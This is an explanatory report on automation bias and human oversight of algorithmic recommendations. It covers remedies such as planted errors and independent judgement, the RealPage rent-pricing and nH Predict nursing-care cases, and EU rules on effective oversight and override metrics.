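Planted cases let operators see rare problems more often. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in 100. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. These people searched without automated advice, so the results may not fully apply to operators checking a recommendation.

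A valuation firm could occasionally give a valuer a wrong estimate for a house whose sale price the firm already knows. If one estimate in 100 is seriously wrong, a valuer who handles 200 a year will meet about two such errors and may never hear about either. One planted error a month would add 12 a year, and the firm could tell the valuer immediately whether they had caught each one. If the firm gave all ten of its valuers the same errors, it could also see whether they tended to miss the same ones.

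The firm would have to withdraw each planted estimate before it reached a client. Valuers might learn to recognise the tests, or look only for the kinds of error the firm had planted. Too many planted errors could also make them reject sound estimates, because the system would seem less reliable than it is.

### Scheduled work without the system

Regular unaided work might preserve people's skills and help them monitor the system. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found in 1996 that people who briefly took over a monitoring task in a flight simulation were better at catching the automation's failures after it resumed.

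The evidence that unaided work preserves professional skill is weaker. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The unaided rate didn't fall at the Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its rooms. If the Polish decline was real, doing some work without the system isn't always enough to preserve skill.

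Working without an accurate system also harms some of the people it would have helped. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, and doctors do one procedure in 20 without it. They would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients a year. Doctors can practise without this harm if they record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is easy with a scan, but not reasonable with a colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to do the procedure twice.

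### Asking several AI systems

The remedies so far all try to improve how one person uses one system. An organisation worried about sameness might instead show people advice from several systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this approach by asking 348 people to predict things such as whether a person earned over $50,000 or whether a defendant would reoffend. In the main experiment, they answered first, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

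People made better decisions with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. On the income task, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five AIs did no better than three. When the five split three to two, people's final decisions were no better than their first answers.

People were much more likely to accept the AIs' advice when the AIs all agreed. On the income task, when all three AIs contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant accepted their advice 90% of the time if it was right and 79% of the time if it was wrong. When one AI dissented, those figures fell to 46% and 40%. The dissent helped people keep their right answers, but it also led them to reject correct advice from the majority.

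Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right about 93% of the time when they all agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba deliberately chose AIs that often disagreed. Kim and colleagues found that commercial language models share many errors, so an operator who consulted three of them would see them agree more often but have less reason to trust that agreement.

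An ensemble would combine the systems' answers into one recommendation and hide the disagreement. A panel shows the operator the disagreement, but if every organisation buys the same panel, all their operators will see the same dissenting answers and the same majority answer, even when the majority is wrong.

### Fitting the advice to the operator

Advice could also differ from person to person. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this with 16 air traffic controllers in a 2016 study. They recorded how each controller kept aircraft apart in a simulation. Later they showed the controllers disguised versions of the same situations, with advice that matched either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers more often accepted advice that matched their own solution, and they responded to it faster.

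There are usually several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, so a system can follow each controller's style without giving anyone wrong advice. It would also leave controllers' methods more varied than a system that gave everyone the same solution. But advice that copies a person's habits will also copy their mistakes, which that person may be especially unlikely to notice. Fügener and colleagues personalised advice for a different reason, to draw on knowledge that each person has and the AI lacks.

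For a decision with one right answer, such as the price of a house, advice that matches each valuer's own opinion would preserve their differences but be useless, because it would only tell them what they already thought.

### Training models to fail separately

Developers could try to make the models themselves fail on different people. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study how to train several accurate models that rarely all misjudge the same person. (Jon Kleinberg also co-wrote the original theorem on monoculture.)

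The most direct way to protect independent judgement is to train each model on separate data. Suppose a model trained on a random sample has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular loan applicant. If three lenders share that model, the chance that all three misjudge the applicant is also 20%. If each lender uses a model trained on its own sample of the same size, the chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but this takes three times as much data. A developer with a fixed amount of data can split it in two and train a model on each half. Each model will usually be less accurate, but Cohen and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the chance that both fail the same person may be lower than the chance that a single model trained on all the data does.

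Another method trains every model on the same data but makes different random choices during training, such as where the model starts. It helps if the mistake about a person came from those choices and not from the data. For methods whose predictions don't depend much on the sample, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all k models misjudging a person is at most:

(2q + √ρ)^k

Here q is the chance that one model misjudges the person, and it must be below one half. ρ is the upper limit on how often two random samples would lead to different predictions about the person if the random choices stayed the same. The bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples. If q is 0.1, ρ is 0.01 and there are three models, the chance that all three misjudge the person is at most 2.7% for at least 90% of samples. But making predictions this stable takes a great deal of data, so Cohen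 and colleagues recommend splitting the data unless a developer needs the stability for another reason.

Neither method can make up for information that the data lack. If one house in 1,000 has an unusual construction, a random sample of 1,000 houses has a 37% chance of including none. With 5,000 houses, the chance falls below 1%. But more sales wouldn't help with the subsiding house, because the data don't record subsidence.

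These mathematical results are about yes-or-no predictions and don't include people who may follow or override a model. Separate models may add little if operators tend to reject wrong advice, but differences between the models will matter much more if operators nearly always accept whatever advice they see.

### Remedies that address both problems

Separate judgement, judging before seeing the AI's advice, and scheduled work without the AI could each reduce both over-reliance and the sameness of people's decisions, because people form an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. The effect on sameness is mostly inferred, since the experiments measured how well individuals or pairs performed, not how similar decisions became across a profession.

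| Remedy | Over-reliance | Sameness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgements with a tie-breaker | Removes the need to judge advice, but lets through more of the AI's errors | Keeps people's opinions independent, but not always the final decisions | A second person for 22% to 49% of cases |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Reduces it in some tasks | Keeps a record of independent opinions, though final answers may still converge | Time, and less use of right advice |
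| Other forcing, such as a delay | Reduces it in some tasks | Little direct effect | Time and unpopularity |
| Explanations | Mixed, and can increase it | No clear effect | Misplaced trust |
| Confidence scores | May reduce it if the scores are accurate | No clear effect | False reassurance about unknown problems |
| Accountability for accuracy | Reduced it in students, but not clearly in pilots | No direct effect | Time and defensive decisions |
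| Failure training and planted cases | Training increases checking, while planted wrong advice needs testing | Can reveal errors that everyone misses | Preparation, and too much suspicion |
| Scheduled unaided work | Can improve monitoring | May preserve independent judgement | Worse decisions while the system is off |
| Panels of AIs | Unanimous panels can increase it | Helps only if the AIs make different errors | More advice to read, and confusion when it conflicts |
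| Advice that matches the operator's style | May increase it | Preserves differences between operators | Repeats the operator's own mistakes |
| Models trained to fail separately | No direct effect | Reduces shared errors if the data contain the missing information | More data, or less accurate models |

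## Does the final say give operators real control?

An operator who finds a mistake in a recommendation also has to be free to correct it. Vendors and agencies often answer worries about a shared algorithm by pointing out that it only recommends and a person decides. How much protection this gives depends on what happens to operators who depart from the recommendation. In two American cases, about rents and nursing care, operators had the final say, but critics alleged that the operators' organisations made it hard to use.

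### Deference and pressure

Operators may accept a wrong recommendation because they believe it, which is psychological deference. They may also accept one they think is wrong, because rejecting it would take time or mean arguing with a manager. The records look the same in both cases, but training people to spot errors won't help with operators who already spot them and accept the recommendation anyway.

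An organisation can apply this pressure by setting a target for how often operators accept recommendations, or by asking for written reasons only when someone overrides the system. It can also set the software to accept recommendations unless somebody intervenes, or blame people for bad overrides but not for following bad advice.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a caseworker thinks a recommendation has a probability p of being wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation would bring her an amount of blame a, overriding a right one would bring blame b, and any override costs c in paperwork. Overriding is better for her only if:

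p > (b + c) / (a + b)

If a and b are both 10 and there is no paperwork, she should override whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If her managers rarely criticise anyone for following the system, so that a falls to 2, and the paperwork costs 1, she should override only if she is at least 92% sure the recommendation is wrong. She would then sign a rejection she thought was 90% likely to be wrong, even though she did not trust the system.

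Ten valuers working under such rules could each form an independent opinion of a house's value and still all report the model's figure. A lender who saw only their reports would conclude that the valuers agreed.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer needs, drawn from earlier work. The first two are "causal power", the ability to change what happens, and "epistemic access", an adequate understanding of the system and the situation. The overseer also needs self-control and "fitting intentions", which include the motivation to do the job attentively. Permission to override provides only causal power, and an acceptance target can change what the operator is trying to achieve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accordingly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

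### How rent recommendations reached many landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American provider of commercial software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. RealPage settled with the department without a trial, so the claims described below remain allegations.

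The amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes two similar products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar. Every night, the software forecast vacancies and applications at each participating building. It also used confidential data from competing landlords, including lease details. By morning it recommended a new rent for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments). When competitors' rents moved, it recommended a change even if the building had about the right number of tenants.

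Some features made the recommendations more alike. When a building had too little history of its own, the software used data from a similar "surrogate" building, so competitors with the same surrogates would get similar recommendations. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at over 80% of its properties.

RealPage also supplied human pricing advisers. In at least 683 zip codes, one adviser was responsible for properties managed by different landlords. A property manager who doubted a recommendation might therefore have to discuss it with someone who also advised another landlord in the same zip code.

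### What it took to reject a recommendation

According to the complaint, property managers had to review the recommendations by 9:30 each morning. They could accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent, or enter a different one. They could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time.

Property managers had to explain each rejection in writing. The reason had to be something the model couldn't take into account, such as building work nearby, and not just a preference for another price. The explanation went to a pricing adviser or, at some companies, to an internal specialist certified by RealPage. An adviser who disagreed would take the matter to the property manager's regional manager.

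The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, this "auto-accept" feature allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, or $60 and $160 on a rent of $2,000. RealPage trained its advisers to persuade landlords who didn't want auto-accept to turn it on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted nothing. Advisers then only had to persuade them to widen the limits.

The Justice Department also alleged that Greystar, one of the largest landlords, gave its standard auto-accept settings to Willow Bridge, a competitor that had asked for them. If so, landlords could copy both a competitor's rents and how much it relies on the software.

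Rejecting a recommendation didn't remove all of the software's influence. After a property manager set the rent for a floor plan, the software adjusted the prices for individual apartments and lease lengths. With a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, these adjustments used confidential data about when competitors' leases would expire. With that setting on, a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents that reflected those data.

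### What RealPage answered

RealPage (2024) had rejected many of these claims in a public statement two months before the lawsuit. The company said its customers set their own rents, had "100% discretion" over recommendations and were never punished for declining them. It also said the software recommended lowering rents as well as raising them, and that properties using it had lower vacancy rates than the national average.

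RealPage and its critics were partly talking about different people. RealPage's customer is the landlord's business, while the operator is a property manager who works there. The business can be free to reject any recommendation even if its employee has to justify each rejection to a supervisor. According to the complaint, one client liked these checks because they stopped property managers from acting on emotion. That client had chosen to rely on the software, and its property managers had limited freedom to reject the recommendations.

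In Hoffman and colleagues' study, the managers who most often overruled a hiring test made worse hires, so an employer can have good reasons to discourage overrides. But a firm that hires badly suffers much of the harm itself. If competing landlords all receive recommendations to charge high rents, they may all profit by accepting them, while their tenants pay more. A property manager's final say is weak protection for tenants if the manager's employer profits from those high rents.

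### What the settlement changed

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bars RealPage from offering software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes" overrides. Customers who use auto-accept must set their own limits. RealPage may not reward customers for accepting recommendations or its staff for getting them to accept. Its software must also allow rents to fall below the market range by as much as they can rise above it.

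Other terms limit how RealPage uses data. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the company generally can't use competitors' confidential data to produce a recommendation. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for up to seven.

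A federal judge had approved the settlement by 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and the court did not decide whether the allegations were true. WSOC-TV confirmed that North Carolina's own case was continuing. In September, a group of states urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal had made their claims moot (Monterose, 2026, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Renters had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) describes the settlements that a court in Tennessee approved in October.

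The federal judgment stops RealPage from making overrides difficult, but landlords can still make them difficult for their own staff. The judgment expressly lets landlords record in the software why staff rejected recommendations. A landlord could keep asking for reasons only when staff disagree with the software, and could use those records against them in appraisals.

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, reached its own settlement in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) lists limits on the company's use of competitors' data and a ban on agreeing with competitors to use a particular pricing product. None of the listed terms concerns how easily the company's staff can override a recommendation.

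The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) argues that recommendations can raise rents even when landlords reject them. Suppose the software told every landlord in a city to raise rents by 20%. Each could safely raise them by 10% instead, expecting competitors to have received similar advice. The institute also thinks RealPage could still recommend prices above the competitive level by applying common rules to permitted data. So easier overrides might give each property manager more control without making landlords' prices independent.

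### A target for nursing-home stays

In health insurance, the documented pressure came from a target. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving hospital. It compared each patient with about six million others in a database.

In November 2023, the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions and later narrowed this to 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, the employee would have to offset each stay that ran longer than predicted with a shorter one.

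UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict was a guide for care providers and families and did not make coverage decisions, which were based on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Even if doctors made every final decision to deny care, a target like this could influence which cases they reviewed and the recommendations in those files.

In an October 2024 report based on insurers' records, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't establish that the algorithm caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong.

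Patients' families had sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of their claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The families also alleged that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% reversal rate may not apply to the other 99,800 denials, but the lack of an appeal doesn't show that a denial was right.

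In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care, but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone. They also had to consider each patient's condition. If an employer judged staff by how closely their decisions matched the prediction, the staff would have a reason not to consider the patient's condition.

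### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can make matters worse. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. He also concluded that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems seem acceptable. Agencies and vendors can use that promise to avoid responsibility for the harm their systems cause.

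One example he discusses is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score in criminal sentencing. The company that sold the score kept its method secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed judges to consider the score, with written warnings about its limits, partly because judges could disagree with it. If judges can't tell when the score is wrong, their freedom to disagree is a poor reason to allow its use.

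Involving a person can also introduce new unfairness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people made pretrial decisions with or without a risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Green would shift the main responsibility from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. That justification would then need public review and approval through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

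However, a review before adoption can't replace somebody who knows the case. It might find that a valuation model has no data on subsidence, but not that a particular house has cracks. People can sometimes provide the protection that Green doubts, especially when they have information the system lacks, as the child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County did.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) suggests judging oversight by whether it reduces risk, which depends on the system's design, the overseer and the working environment. On this view, evidence that oversight often fails is a reason to require better conditions for it.

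Green could accept much of this, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and doesn't want to remove people from every decision. If an agency lacks that evidence but would use the algorithm anyway, a weak check is better than none. But the check has done harm if the agency adopted a bad system, or a court allowed it, because of the promise of human review.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

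Awareness may not be enough, since noticing the system's mistakes did little to help participants in Vicente and Matute's study. The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer that punished every override would find it hard to argue that its overseers had authority. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly forbids acceptance targets.

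These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

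Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having somebody sign each one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court hearing the case had found that lenders refused almost every applicant with a low score.

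The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. If scoring didn't count as a decision, the person might have no effective way to get an explanation, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything.

A vendor can therefore fall under the rule because its clients defer to it, whether from trust or under pressure. One company may then have to answer for a score that many lenders use. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow the scores to count as drawing "strongly" on them. Article 22 also protects individuals from decisions about them, so it probably wouldn't cover a recommended rent for a group of apartments.

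In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, and that a mathematical formula alone isn't enough. In guidance on human oversight of automated decisions published that September, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, questioned the assumption that adding a person is enough to prevent harm.

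### What an override rate can show

Regulators and managers often look at how many recommendations people override. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Panoptykon attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

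A low override rate could result from an excellent system that rarely needs correcting, rather than from staff deferring to it. A high rate is also ambiguous, because staff may be catching mistakes or overruling good advice out of habit or prejudice.

How independent landlords appear also depends on what counts as an override. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. But nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. The Justice Department and the American Antitrust Institute argue that the gap between the recommended and final rents is more informative than the acceptance rate.

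The gap between the recommended rent and the final rent can also mislead. If yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,040, a property manager who rejects any increase is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. A manager who took half of every recommended 4% increase would have an acceptance rate of zero, but after ten increases the rent would be about 22% higher. To measure the software's influence, an investigator would need to know what rent the manager would have set without it.

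An overall override rate can also hide a kind of recommendation that people never override. Suppose an algorithm recommends that a lender refuse 20 applicants with low scores and accept 80 with high scores. The lender's staff refuse all 20 low scorers, and 30 of the high scorers for other reasons. They have overridden 30% of the recommendations, but none of the recommendations to refuse. The lender should therefore report overrides separately for each kind of recommendation.

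Time per case is a more direct sign of nominal control. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its system. Nobody could read a patient's file in that time, though denying some claims may not require reading it. An agency should compare the time spent on each case with the time needed to read the evidence. If a caseworker has seven and a half minutes per claim and the medical letters take ten minutes to read, most recommendations will get at best a partial check.

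The agency should also break down overrides by operator. An average of 5% could mean that ten operators each override about 5% of recommendations, or that one overrides half and the other nine override none. If each operator handles 200 similar cases and has the same 5% chance of overriding each one, the chance that a given operator overrides none is less than one in 20,000. Nine operators with no overrides would therefore need an explanation, such as a manager who discourages overriding. The agency should record how often supervisors reverse overrides too, although operators who expect a reversal may stop overriding.

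Outcomes after overrides show whether operators were right to disagree, but not which errors they accepted. Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and operators override it 30 times, 20 of them correctly. Two thirds of their overrides are right, but they have accepted 30 of the system's 50 errors. To find such errors, the agency could have somebody recheck a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the recommendation. A sample of 100 would contain about three errors.

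Some outcomes never appear in the records. An employer doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and an insurer may not learn whether another week of care would have helped a patient. Rechecking the original evidence can partly make up for this, if it includes everything the operator should have considered.

Organisations that share an algorithm could learn more by combining their override records. If staff at ten hospitals override the same sepsis model for the same kind of patient, the model probably has a fault that no single hospital has enough cases to detect. Competing landlords can't safely do the same, because their override records could reveal their pricing strategies. The RealPage judgment treats such strategies, and landlords' software settings, as competitively sensitive information.
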